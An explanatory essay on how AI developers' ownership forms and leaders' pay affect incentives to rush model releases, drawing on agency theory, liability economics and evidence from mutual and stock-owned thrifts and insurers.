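# How ownership form and leader pay shape risk-taking at AI developers

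## What owners and leaders gain or lose when a developer hurries

Companies that train advanced AI models, known as developers, regularly have to choose between releasing a new system soon and holding it back for more safety work. An early release can win customers and investors, but it also makes failures more likely, and some of the damage may fall on people with no stake in the company. The decision depends partly on convictions and laws, and partly on who gains if haste succeeds and who loses if it fails. The company's ownership form largely determines what investors stand to gain or lose, while the leader's gains and losses depend on pay and shareholdings. The leader here is the chief executive or a founder with real power over the timing of training and release.

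AI developers differ in both ownership form and leader pay. Several are ordinary corporations. Others are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI capped its investors' returns until 2025. Leaders' stakes range from no equity to awards worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

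The underlying worry is much older than AI. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a founding article on conflicts of interest inside companies, opens with Adam Smith's 1776 remark that directors managing other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

### What is left over, and who gets it

A firm promises fixed payments to most of the people it deals with, such as wages to staff, rent to landlords and interest to lenders. The right to whatever remains after those payments is called the residual claim. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain this arrangement as a way to concentrate uncertainty in one group. That group bears the difference between the firm's unpredictable income and its promised payments, so the firm's other contracts need less monitoring and adjustment. In a large corporation, the group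 is the shareholders, who don't need any other role in the firm and can sell their claims to anyone.

The holder of an ordinary residual claim can gain without limit but, because of limited liability, can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the firm does. Jensen and Meckling point out that this rule moves risk without removing any. In their example, if General Motors' shareholders had to cover its debts, each would need to keep track of what the company owed and how rich the other shareholders were. It could easily be cheaper for the company to pay its lenders a higher interest rate and let them carry the risk of non-payment.

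Lenders agree to that bargain and charge interest for the risk. Outside harm is damage to people who are neither owners nor paid to bear it. Limited liability also moves risk onto these bystanders, who have not agreed to it and receive no compensation.

### Managers against owners, owners against everyone else

Shareholders of a large company have to hire someone to run it. Jensen and Meckling call this an agency relationship, in which one party engages another to act on its behalf and gives it some power to decide. A manager who owns 95% of the firm loses only 95 cents of every dollar wasted, and the incentive to be careful weakens as that share falls. Much of Jensen and Meckling's analysis concerns perks such as pleasant offices, but they suspect lost effort matters more, because a manager with a small stake may not bother with difficult new ventures. They count three costs of the relationship: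 what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains after both.

Companies normally contain this by dividing control over decisions. Fama and Jensen split any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. Where the people in charge bear little of the financial effect of their choices, Fama and Jensen expect an organisation to survive only if the people who approve and check decisions are different from those who propose and carry them out. They find this pattern in corporations, nonprofits and mutuals, which are financial firms owned by their depositors or policyholders. At a developer, the leader would typically propose a release date and the board could refuse it, so it matters who elects the board.

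A firm's owners also have a conflict with its lenders. Jensen and Meckling imagine an entrepreneur who puts in $10,000 and borrows $100 million. This owner has a strong incentive to try long shots, because most of the gains from a success would go to the owner and most of the losses from a failure would fall on the lenders. Taking a gamble whose gains go to owners and whose losses fall partly on others is called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling show that the incentive exists even when two projects have the same expected payoff and the same total value. Shares in an indebted firm work like an option to buy the firm back from its lenders, and an option is worth more when the possible outcomes vary more. Switching to the more volatile project therefore raises the value of the shares and lowers the value of the debt by the same amount.

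If lenders expect the gamble, they pay less for the firm's bonds or demand restrictions before lending, so the owner bears the cost. Similarly, when a founder sells shares, buyers who foresee slacker management offer a lower price, and the founder bears the whole fall in value. Much of the theory's optimism about private arrangements depends on people anticipating harm and adjusting their terms, which outsiders cannot do. People who might suffer from a badly tested AI model sign no contract with its developer and set no price. Competition doesn't help them much either. In Fama and Jensen's account, the form of organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. Neither the price nor the costs include damage to third parties unless a court or regulator requires it.

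### Three meanings of risk

When people call a company risky they may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be a poor guide to another.

People who call a developer risky may mean that its profits are volatile. A firm with even odds of being worth 90 or 110 next year is riskier in this sense than one certain to be worth 100, even if neither is close to collapse or has harmed anyone. This kind of risk matters little to a shareholder with many other investments.

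People who call a developer's haste risky may mean that the firm could fail. Shareholders would then lose their investment, lenders would lose part of what they lent, and staff would lose their jobs. A developer can fail just because its product sells badly, with no effect on bystanders.

Risk can also mean the chance that a firm will harm outsiders, which can happen while its profits stay steady and it stays solvent. If criminals use a model to commit fraud and nobody can trace the fraud back to it, the developer's accounts won't change. Accounts record such harm only once someone makes the firm pay for it, so it is much harder to study than profits or bankruptcies. A finding that some type of owner prefers steady profits therefore does not by itself show that this type of owner protects the public.

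### Who owns the main developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index, has compiled the developers' legal forms. Some have changed since then, and the table shows the legal forms as of December 2026.

| Developer | Ownership form |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation; not listed |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most of the board; listed in November 2026 |
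| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit company since 2024, now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit company |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit company |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary for-profit company |

Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a cap limited what investors and employees could earn, and the rest was to go to the nonprofit. Every shareholder now holds regular equity that grows in proportion to the company's value (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). When the change took effect, the nonprofit foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the remaining 47% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a stock-market listing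 in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus, part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. xAI, by contrast, became a benefit corporation soon after its founding in 2023 but gave up that status in May 2024.

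Developers choose their ownership forms, which makes the effects of those forms hard to compare. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen's work, makes the general point that forms of organisation differ in how costly they make conflicts of interest, so different activities end up in different forms. Founders who already worry about safety may choose a PBC, so if their company then behaves cautiously, the legal form may explain little of that caution.

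### The release example

A small example with invented numbers makes the incentives easier to follow. Read each unit as a billion dollars.

A developer has a new model ready. If it delays the release to finish its safety work, the company is worth 100 and nobody gets hurt. If it rushes, there is an 80% chance that the release goes well and the company is worth 130. There is a 20% chance that the release goes badly, leaving the company worth nothing and causing outsiders harm of 200.

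| | Delay | Rush, goes well (0.8) | Rush, goes badly (0.2) | Rush, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 100 | 130 | 0 | 104 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0 | −200 | −40 |
| Everyone | 100 | 130 | −200 | 64 |

Owners who care only about the average payoff will rush, because rushing gives them 0.8 × 130 = 104 on average and waiting gives them 100. Counting the harm to others, rushing yields 104 − 0.2 × 200 = 64, far worse than waiting. The results differ because limited liability keeps the owners' payoff from falling below zero in the bad case, so other people bear the 200 in harm.

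These owners have a reason to avoid failure, since it wipes out their investment. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is q instead of 0.2. Owners rush as long as 130 × (1 − q) exceeds 100, which means q is below about 23%. Counting everyone's gains and losses, rushing makes sense only if 130 × (1 − q) − 200q exceeds 100, which means q is below about 9%. When q is between about 9% and 23%, owners therefore rush even though the expected harm to others outweighs their own expected gain.

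Debt widens that range. If the developer owes its lenders 50, owners keep 50 after a delay. After a rush they keep 80 with probability 0.8, an average of 64. Their expected gain from rushing grows from 4 to 14, and the extra 10 comes from the lenders, who expected 50 and now expect 40. Lenders can protect themselves with interest rates and loan conditions, as Jensen and Meckling describe. The outsiders' expected loss of 40 does not change.

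### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

The law cannot make the failed company in the example pay for the damage it caused, because the company has nothing left. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 will treat the accident exactly like one that costs $30,000.

In the model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, which costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage ℓ. The best level for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident but has assets y smaller than ℓ can lose only y, and so minimises x + p(x)y instead. The injurer therefore takes less care when y is lower, and none when y is low enough.

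Shavell separates two consequences. Firms will take up dangerous activities that they should avoid. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Firms will also spend too little on making those activities safe. The release example shows both. The first mistake is rushing at all. To see the second, suppose a rushing developer could buy extra testing that halves the chance of disaster to 0.1. Owners would pay up to 13 for it, because it raises their average from 104 to 117. Its total value is 33, because it also removes 20 of expected harm to others. If the testing costs 25, the owners turn it down.

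A financial reserve can lead owners to wait rather than rush. If the developer has an extra 50 in cash that victims could claim, delay is worth 150 to its owners. Rushing is worth 154 before damages and 144 after subtracting 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the owners wait. In this example, any reserve above 20 is enough to make them wait, although 20 would cover only a tenth of the harm. The result depends on rushing being worth only 4 more than delay when there is no reserve. Still, it suggests that a rich company has more reason to be careful than a poor one facing the same gamble, provided courts can reach its money.

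*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed. It could pay for a very large accident, though the same reading puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its market value, which briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, is a poor measure of what victims could collect, because a disaster large enough to produce such claims would also lower the share price. Small firms reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds a classic judgment-proof problem among companies that sell legal help from AI, many of them young and short of funds.

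Most of the evidence that firms respond this way comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the argument to developers of the most advanced models, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability and notes that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes there, though it also acknowledges complications in the literature. It is still unclear how strong the effect is at AI developers.

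Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's case, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the buyer would never have borne. In the release example, an insurer that can see whether the developer has done its safety work charges a fair premium of 40 for rushing and nothing for waiting. Rushing then leaves the owners with 64 and waiting leaves them with 100, so they wait. An insurer that cannot see this must charge 40 either way, which leaves the owners with 64 if they rush and 60 if they wait, so they rush. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion more generally: compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they cannot. Care would be hard to observe at an AI developer, because an insurer would have to judge the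 quality of safety testing from outside.

The other remedies also have gaps. A minimum asset requirement excludes small firms that could have paid for the average harm they cause. Safety regulation is only as effective as the regulator's knowledge of what to require. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or other connected party, which helps if that party has money and some control. Criminal penalties differ because they apply to individuals, and a prison sentence is just as severe when the company has little money.

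### The leader's choice

Owners seldom set release dates themselves. Suppose the leader owns a share b of the developer and expects future salary worth 0.01, or $10 million, which the leader loses if the company fails. Assume first that the leader is risk-neutral, caring only about the average payoff.

Delay gives the leader 100b + 0.01.

Rushing gives 104b + 0.8 × 0.01 = 104b + 0.008.

The leader gains more by rushing than by waiting when 4b is greater than 0.002, which means when b, the leader's share of the company, exceeds 0.0005, or 0.05%. A leader who earns only a salary has nothing to gain by rushing and something to lose, so waits. Pay researchers use the term delta for a leader's exposure to the company's value and express it per $1,000 of that value, so the threshold is a delta of 50 cents, and a 1% share has a delta of $10.

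Jensen and Meckling allow for non-monetary benefits of running a firm, and the prestige of being first with a famous model could be one of them. If a leader with no shares values the prestige of success at more than 0.0025 ($2.5 million), rushing is again the better choice for that leader, so a lack of equity does not guarantee caution.

Most people are also averse to risk. Logarithmic utility is a common way to represent this. Each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, so losing a given sum changes satisfaction more than gaining it would. In this example, the leader's wealth consists of a 1% share of the company, worth 1 after a delay and 1.3 after a successful rush, plus any wealth held elsewhere.

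| Wealth outside the company | Delay | Rush | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 2.01 = 0.698 | 0.8 × ln 2.31 + 0.2 × ln 1 = 0.670 | Delay |
| 10 | ln 11.01 = 2.3988 | 0.8 × ln 11.31 + 0.2 × ln 10 = 2.4011 | Rush |

The two leaders hold the same share in the same company and face the same odds. Failure would halve the total wealth of the leader with 1 outside the company, and the possible gain of 0.3 does not make up for that. The leader with 10 outside would lose less than a tenth of total wealth. Hurrying becomes worthwhile for a leader once outside wealth exceeds about 3.1.

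A bigger stake can encourage either rushing or delay. If the richer leader's share rises from 1% to 10%, delay again scores higher, 2.996 against 2.969, because half of that leader's fortune now depends on the company. With these odds, and ignoring the small salary, a leader of this type rushes when the stake is worth less than roughly a third of his or her other wealth. Predicting the leader's choice therefore requires knowing both the share of the company and how much of the leader's own wealth it represents, which outsiders often find harder to learn.

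Owners would object to the cautious leader because each delay costs them 4 on average. Fama and Jensen count such caution among the drawbacks of concentrating ownership in the people who make decisions, since those people cannot spread their risks and so invest less in risky projects. Boards can counter this caution with stock options, which raise vega, the leader's gain from a more volatile company. In the release example, the options would align the leader with the shareholders and leave the public worse off. The conflict between manager and owner, which company law and pay committees try hard to reduce, protects outsiders in this case.

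### What the example leaves out

The example's most serious omission is competition from rivals. It assumes that a developer that waits is still worth 100. If a competitor would take some of its customers in the meantime, the developer might be worth only 80, and the owners' gain from rushing would rise from 4 to 24. The public case for delay may weaken too, because some of the harm could come from the competitor's model anyway. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic tells investors that the business will lose to rivals if it does not get AI to speed up its own development.

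However, reputation can make owners prefer to wait, even without legal pressure, if careful releases earn the developer trust worth more than 4. This is plausible when business customers would drop an unreliable supplier, but it seems less likely for harms that customers never see.

The basic numbers leave out liability, and the version with a cash reserve assumes that victims win every case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes a very different situation for AI legal services, where providers limit their liability by contract and users who want compensation must prove a technically difficult case at a cost that many cannot afford. A solvent company may therefore ignore harms that it could easily pay for. Courts might also hold a developer liable only if it was careless, rather than for every accident. Shavell shows that this rule gives stronger incentives, because a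 firm that takes proper care owes nothing, but the court has to know what proper care is.

Finally, the example assumes that the leader keeps all outside wealth after a failure. That would be wrong for a catastrophe that killed the leader or wrecked the economy that gives the wealth its value. The risk-neutral leader with a 1% share gains 0.038 on average by rushing. If failure, which has a probability of one in five, also brought a personal loss worth more than 0.19, the leader would wait. If only one rushed release in a thousand ended in such a catastrophe, the personal loss would have to exceed 38, or $38 billion, to change the decision. Even a leader who valued survival that highly would be leaving out the many other people the same event could kill.

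## Risk-taking at mutual and stock-owned financial firms

The numbers in the release example are invented, and there are too few AI developers to test it statistically. A similar choice can be tested with American savings institutions, known as thrifts, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Some thrifts are stock firms, and others are depositor-owned mutuals with no shares to sell. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger point out in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (2025) that both forms work under the same regulations and differ only in their governance and in how easily they can raise outside money.

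### A gamble with insured deposits

Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 95, which leaves 5 for its shareholders. It could gamble the assets and end up with either 120 or 70, with equal probability. A public insurance fund repays depositors in full if the thrift cannot.

| | Carry on | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
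| Shareholders | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Depositors | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Deposit insurer | 0 | 0 | −25 | −12.5 |

The gamble loses 5 on average, yet it raises the shareholders' expected payoff from 5 to 12.5, because the insurer bears an expected loss of 12.5. Unlike ordinary lenders, insured depositors have no reason to charge more for the risk, because they get their 95 either way.

Shareholders are more tempted to gamble when they have less of their own capital at stake. If the thrift owed only 75, they would have 25 without the gamble and an average of 22.5 with it, so they would not gamble. With these odds, they gamble only when their capital is below 20.

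In a mutual without deposit insurance, the same people hold both the fixed claim and the residual claim. They would be exchanging 100 for an average of 95, and the shareholders' gain disappears because it came at the depositors' expense. Esty (1997) starts from this idea in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*. He expects stock thrifts to take more risk because different people can hold the two claims.

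Deposit insurance complicates the argument. If insured depositors could collect the surplus, they would receive 120 or 95, an average of 107.5, and gain the same 7.5 as shareholders. In practice they cannot, because a mutual pays its depositors the promised interest and adds anything left over to its reserves (Rasmusen 1988, *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*). Depositors can move their money elsewhere, but they cannot sell a share of those reserves. A mutual's legal owners therefore get almost nothing from a successful gamble, and its behaviour depends on what its managers want.

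### What a mutual's managers stand to lose

Depositors seldom try to influence those managers. Rasmusen cites the president of a San Diego savings and loan association who admitted that nobody had come to its annual meetings in thirty years. At Prudential, then a mutual insurer, 593 of 18.7 million policyholders voted in 1968. Many stock firms also have passive owners, but an outsider can buy up their shares and dismiss the managers, which is impossible at a mutual.

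Managers with secure jobs at a mutual can get more than they would earn elsewhere, through high salaries, light workloads or jobs for their relatives. Rasmusen calls this surplus "perks". Because the law limits how much managers can take and they hold no shares, they gain little from a large profit, but they lose their perks permanently if the firm fails. A stock thrift can pay its managers in shares or options, so they also gain when a risky investment succeeds.

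Rasmusen models this with a bank that takes deposits of 20 and chooses among three investments. A safe one turns each unit into 1.2. A risky one turns it into 0.8 or 1.7 with equal chance, and a bad one, which loses money on average, into 0.1 or 1.8. Depositors cannot see which investment the bank picks.

Suppose a stock bank promises savers 33 if its investment succeeds and 15 if it fails. The risky investment would cover exactly these payments after the manager's wage of 1. Once the bank has the money, however, its shareholders prefer the bad investment. If it succeeds, 35 remains after the wage and they keep 2. If it fails, they lose nothing because they have put in no capital. Savers who understand this will not believe the promise. A mutual's manager picks the safe investment, which returns 24, and takes a wage of 1 and perks of 0.5. Savers are certain to receive the remaining 22.5.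 If savers could see the investments, the stock bank would win their business, since it could hold a capital reserve and pay them more.

The argument does not depend on managers being kind. Rasmusen writes that an altruist with a taste for high-risk securities is worse for a saver than "a risk-averse scoundrel".

A mutual's manager has reason to be cautious only while he still has something to lose. Suppose losses have cut a mutual thrift's assets to 90, against deposits of 95. If the manager does nothing, regulators will close the thrift. A gamble that adds 20 or loses 30 with equal probability gives him an even chance of keeping his job, but raises the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 17.5. Rasmusen accepts this exception, and in 1988 he expected struggling mutuals to make many exceptionally risky loans unless regulators stopped them.

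The record from before deposit insurance mostly fits his account. In 1933, 4,000 commercial banks failed (27.7% of the total), compared with only four of several hundred mutual savings banks. Savings and loan associations, most of them also mutual, had a failure rate of 0.8% that year, but in 1938 their rate was 3.1%, against 0.55% for commercial banks. Many of these associations had frozen their deposits early in the Depression and formally failed only years later. Commercial banks also made different kinds of loans, so ownership alone may not explain the differences in failure rates.

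### Thrifts in the 1980s

The savings and loan crisis allowed later studies to compare thrifts with one another. As Sharma (2022) describes in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, thrifts had lent for decades at fixed rates, and when interest rates jumped in the early 1980s, they paid more on deposits than they earned on loans. Policymakers responded by letting them make business and commercial property loans and invest in property directly. They also lowered the capital that thrifts had to hold and adopted accounting rules that made some insolvent thrifts look solvent. As in the deposit example, many thrifts now had insured deposits, little capital and new ways to gamble.

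In *Corporate Ownership and the Thrift Crisis*, Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar (1993) compared several measures of risk at mutual, stock and converted thrifts from 1981 to 1989. According to Balla and colleagues' summary, the paper found that stock thrifts were riskier than mutuals, as were thrifts that had converted from mutual to stock form before 1980, when managers faced fewer restrictions after a conversion. Such restrictions may therefore reduce the effect of conversion on risk.

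Esty found a similar result using different measures. Stock thrifts' profits varied more than mutuals' between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership moved money into riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. Esty measured volatility rather than failure, but comparing the same thrifts before and after conversion removes the effect of lasting differences between thrifts.

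A companion article, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), follows just two thrifts, similar before 1983, from 1983 to 1988. One stayed mutual, and the other adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. That strategy eventually destroyed the thrift, but its controlling shareholders still received large payouts.

The payouts show how owners can profit even when a gamble fails. In the deposit example, shareholders get nothing in the bad case. If they first paid themselves a dividend of 3, they would keep it, and the insurer would lose 28 instead of 25. Two thrifts are too few to show that the practice was common, but other evidence suggests it was. According to Balla and colleagues, Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts in this period paid dividends instead of keeping their earnings.

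### Conversions and the problem of choice

Thrifts, like AI developers, chose their ownership form, which weakens all these comparisons. Managers who already wanted to take more risk may have converted their thrifts to stock ownership for that reason, so the conversion itself may not have led them to take more risk.

Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied New England savings institutions that converted from mutual to stock ownership and found signs of both effects. The region had 468 savings institutions at the start of 1983. Twelve had already converted, and another 128 converted later, 68 of them in 1986. By the time she wrote in 1992, 4% of the mutual institutions and 11% of the stock-owned ones had failed.

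The conversions raised a great deal of capital, and the new shareholders expected a return on it. Savings banks that converted in 1986 and 1987 grew by as much as 30% in a year. Construction loans rose from 2.9% of their assets in 1985 to 7.3% in 1988, compared with a rise from 1.9% to 4.5% at mutuals. After the property market fell, the converted banks wrote off an average of 2.1% of their loans in 1990, compared with 0.8% at the mutuals.

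These banks had more capital than the mutuals in 1988, 10.6% of assets against 8.7%, and still took more risk. From the deposit example alone, one would expect banks with more capital to take less risk. Simons concludes that high capital pressures managers to find high-payoff investments, and that regulators should not treat capital as a substitute for supervision.

Managers had personal reasons to convert. Depositors had the first right to buy the new shares, but on average fewer than 5% of them did, while managers and directors bought 20% of the shares. The offer price was usually below the market price. Among 55 New England thrifts that converted in 1986, the average gain was 62% by March 1987. Most of that gain was gone a year later. At thrifts whose shares had fallen by the end of 1987, insiders were more likely to have added to their holdings than to have sold. Simons takes this as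 a sign of overconfidence rather than deception.

The savings banks that converted to stock ownership in 1986 and 1987 were already taking more risk before they converted. In 1983–85, they held more business, construction and commercial property loans than other mutuals, and the gap widened after conversion. Simons infers that the managers who converted their banks already had an appetite for risk, and that conversion then increased their risk-taking. Her figures cannot show how much of the later gap would have opened without conversion.

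Jahera, Page and Hudson (2006), in *Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans*, studied a calmer period and found no such effect. They tracked 154 thrifts that converted in 1992 and 1993, for up to three years before and after, and compared them with thrifts that kept their form. Overall, they detected no significant change in financial strategy. Holdings of junk bonds stayed flat and direct investments shrank. Bonds rated below investment grade grew by about 0.6 percentage points over three years, but they grew by about the same amount at established stock thrifts.

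This finding limits how far anyone can generalise from the 1980s, but Jahera and colleagues did not measure construction lending or failures, where the danger was greatest. By 1992 the weakest thrifts had gone, and almost all the converting thrifts had ample capital. Capital alone cannot explain why the two studies differ, because New England's converting thrifts also had plenty of it. They converted during a property boom, which may explain the difference.

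A cleaner comparison would come from places where firms cannot choose their ownership form, because differences in risk between types of owner there cannot come from risk-loving managers switching form. *Does Ownership Affect Bank Profitability* makes this point about banking systems in which the law restricts the choice. Some European countries have savings banks organised as foundations, which have no shareholders. *The Effect of Government Ownership on Bank Profitability and Risk* notes that the OECD's 2000 report on Spain recommended considering a shift of such banks towards stock ownership.

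Spain's savings banks show that a firm without shareholders is not necessarily careful. Many lent heavily to property developers before 2008 and needed rescues or forced mergers afterwards. Regional politicians influenced many of their boards and had their own reasons to favour building. Removing shareholders removes one motive for taking excessive risks, but the people who gain control may have other motives for taking them.

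### When the law changes who pays for failure

Another way to address the problem that firms choose their ownership form is to study how existing firms respond when the law changes the consequences of failure. Their ownership forms are already set, and they don't choose when the law changes.

Until February 1989, the insurer of thrift deposits often gave failed thrifts money to keep them running, which left shareholders with something of value. It had rescued nearly 70% of the thrifts that failed. After the insurer became insolvent, the government replaced it with an agency that could only close or sell failed thrifts. Rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989, and then to none.

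Sharma expected stock thrifts to respond more than mutuals because stock thrifts' shareholders now faced losing everything, while deposit insurance covered mutuals' depositors both before and after the announcement. She measured the change in each part of stock thrifts' balance sheets after the announcement and subtracted the change at mutuals. Relative to mutuals, stock thrifts moved strongly into securities, which were safer, and away from loans on blocks of flats. Construction lending and direct property investment rose slightly, against the general pattern.

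Sharma then estimated what stock thrifts would have done if they had responded as mutuals did. They would have made $3.6 billion in business loans and loans on blocks of flats, instead of $1.1 billion, and held almost no securities, instead of about $4.5 billion. In the introduction to her article, she gives a lower figure for the extra lending, $2.14 billion.

Congress also tightened capital rules and supervision in 1989. Sharma's subtraction removes any effect that was equal for both forms, but it would not remove the effect of a capital rule that affected stock thrifts more because they already had less capital. The direction of the result still fits the deposit example well. Shareholders became more cautious when the government stopped absorbing their losses, while mutuals, which had less reason to gamble, changed little.

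If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders' claims, much as deposit insurance repays savers. NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* explains that this protection may encourage risk-taking, especially at insurers close to insolvency, which have little left to lose. States introduced these funds for property and liability insurers between 1969 and 1982, according to the working paper *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* by Mayers, Lee and Smith. The published version, *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997), found that insurers' investments became riskier after states introduced the funds, but the increase was statistically significant only at stock insurers.

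A rise that is significant in one group but not in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. Self-selection could also affect the comparison, because managers who like risk may both prefer the stock form and react more eagerly when someone else starts to cover the losses. Still, protection spread in one industry and shrank in the other, and stock firms responded in the direction the theory predicts both times.

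Stock insurers also seem to take more risk in their ordinary business. *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (Lamm-Tennant and Starks, 1993) found that the loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums, varied more from year to year at stock insurers than at mutuals. Stock insurers also did relatively more of their business in riskier types of cover and riskier states. Someone has to insure risky customers, so this is not in itself a sign of recklessness. Mutuals can also fail, as Mutual Benefit, a life insurer with a long reputation for caution, did in 1991.

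### The housing boom and bust

The most detailed evidence comes from the housing crash. Balla and colleagues followed 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006 and were at least five years old. Between 2007 and 2013, 17 of the 743 mutuals failed (2.3%), compared with 48 of the 417 stock thrifts (11.5%).

On average, stock thrifts were larger than mutual thrifts, had less capital and were in states where unemployment rose further. Balla and colleagues therefore used a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each trait changes the probability of failure, holding the others constant. Besides ownership, it included each thrift's size, capital, earnings, overdue loans and types of lending, along with the worst fall in house prices and rise in unemployment in its state.

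Mutual ownership still predicted a lower chance of failure. Its probit coefficient was −0.431 (p = 0.009), so a difference this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred samples if ownership had no effect. The predicted failure rate for a thrift with average traits was 2.47%, and treating every thrift as a stock firm would have raised it by about two percentage points.

The same estimates imply a failure rate of about 1.7% for an otherwise average mutual thrift and 4.6% for an otherwise average stock thrift. Stock thrifts failed five times as often as mutuals in the raw figures, but a little under three times as often after adjusting for other traits, so those traits account for a good part of the gap.

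The evidence is weaker in a version of the regression that allowed the effect of ownership to vary by regulator. Among thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that oversaw most of the sample, mutuals' advantage was no longer statistically significant. The raw failure rates in this group were 2.9% for mutuals and 12.7% for stock thrifts, but many of the stock thrifts had made large construction loans, which explained much of the difference.

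A thrift's concentration in construction and land development loans predicted its failure. This was true of no other type of loan, including home mortgages, where the crisis began. Eighty-one thrifts, 67 of them stock thrifts, had put at least a fifth of their assets into construction and land development loans. Twenty of the 81 failed, almost a third of all the failures in the sample.

The probit holds construction lending constant, so it compares mutuals with stock thrifts that had the same level of construction lending. If stock ownership was one reason thrifts took on this risk, the estimate leaves out that part of its effect and understates the full influence of ownership.

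Balla and colleagues examined the risks thrifts took from 2001, when few did much construction lending, to the end of 2006. Among the 1,123 thrifts that survived the period, the share of assets in construction loans rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The rise was 1.8 points smaller at mutuals than at similar stock thrifts. Mutuals' assets also grew by 19 percentage points less over the five years, and mutuals were less likely to use brokered deposits, a source of funding that regulators associate with risk. Mutuals had higher Z-scores, meaning that it would take a larger loss, relative to the usual swings in a thrift's earnings, to wipe out their capital.

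Ownership and the other factors in the construction-lending regression together explained only 5% of the variation between thrifts.

The thrifts that survived may also have been unusual. Between 2001 and 2006, 35% of the stock thrifts disappeared, nearly all through mergers, compared with 4% of the mutuals. Balla and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which first estimates each thrift's chance of surviving and then adjusts the comparison for it. They found no sign of bias in the results for construction lending and asset growth. But mutuals' advantage in Z-score shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. They did not run this test on the fourth result, for brokered deposits.

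The failed result is hard to interpret. The correction needs a trait that affects survival without directly affecting the measure of risk. Of the three traits Balla and colleagues used, only 2001 earnings clearly predicted survival, and a Z-score depends partly on earnings. It would be reasonable to set the Z-score aside and rely on construction lending, which is also the measure most closely connected to actual failures.

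At the worst point of the bust, the share of home mortgages in trouble was also about 15% lower at mutuals than at stock thrifts of similar size in similar local conditions. This difference appeared among thrifts supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision and was almost absent among other thrifts. Thrifts with many construction loans also had worse home mortgages, which suggests that they were generally lax about lending.

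### Mutuals that sell shares

Mutuals may instead be cautious because they have limited ways to raise capital, in which case who controls them might matter little. They cannot issue ordinary shares, so their capital has to come from retained profits. This forces them to grow slowly and gives them a reason to build up a cushion. In the 2006 sample, average capital was 13.0% of assets at mutuals and 10.5% at stock thrifts.

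A hybrid form helps separate the two explanations. Since 1987, American law has let a mutual thrift set up a mutual holding company, which belongs to the depositors. In the usual arrangement, the thrift becomes a stock firm owned by an intermediate company. The mutual holding company keeps a majority of the intermediate company's shares and can sell the rest to outside investors, who can trade them. The sale gives the thrift new capital, and the depositors formally keep control.

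Outside shareholders give a mutual holding company's thrift some of the incentives of a stock thrift. They want dividends, and the holding company often waives its own so that more can go to them. The thrift can also pay its managers in shares. Balla and colleagues found 67 of these part-mutual, part-stock thrifts in their sample and counted them as mutuals.

| | All mutuals (743) | Hybrids (67) | Stock thrifts (417) |
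|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, share of assets (median) | 11.4% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Construction loans, share of assets (median) | 2.6% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
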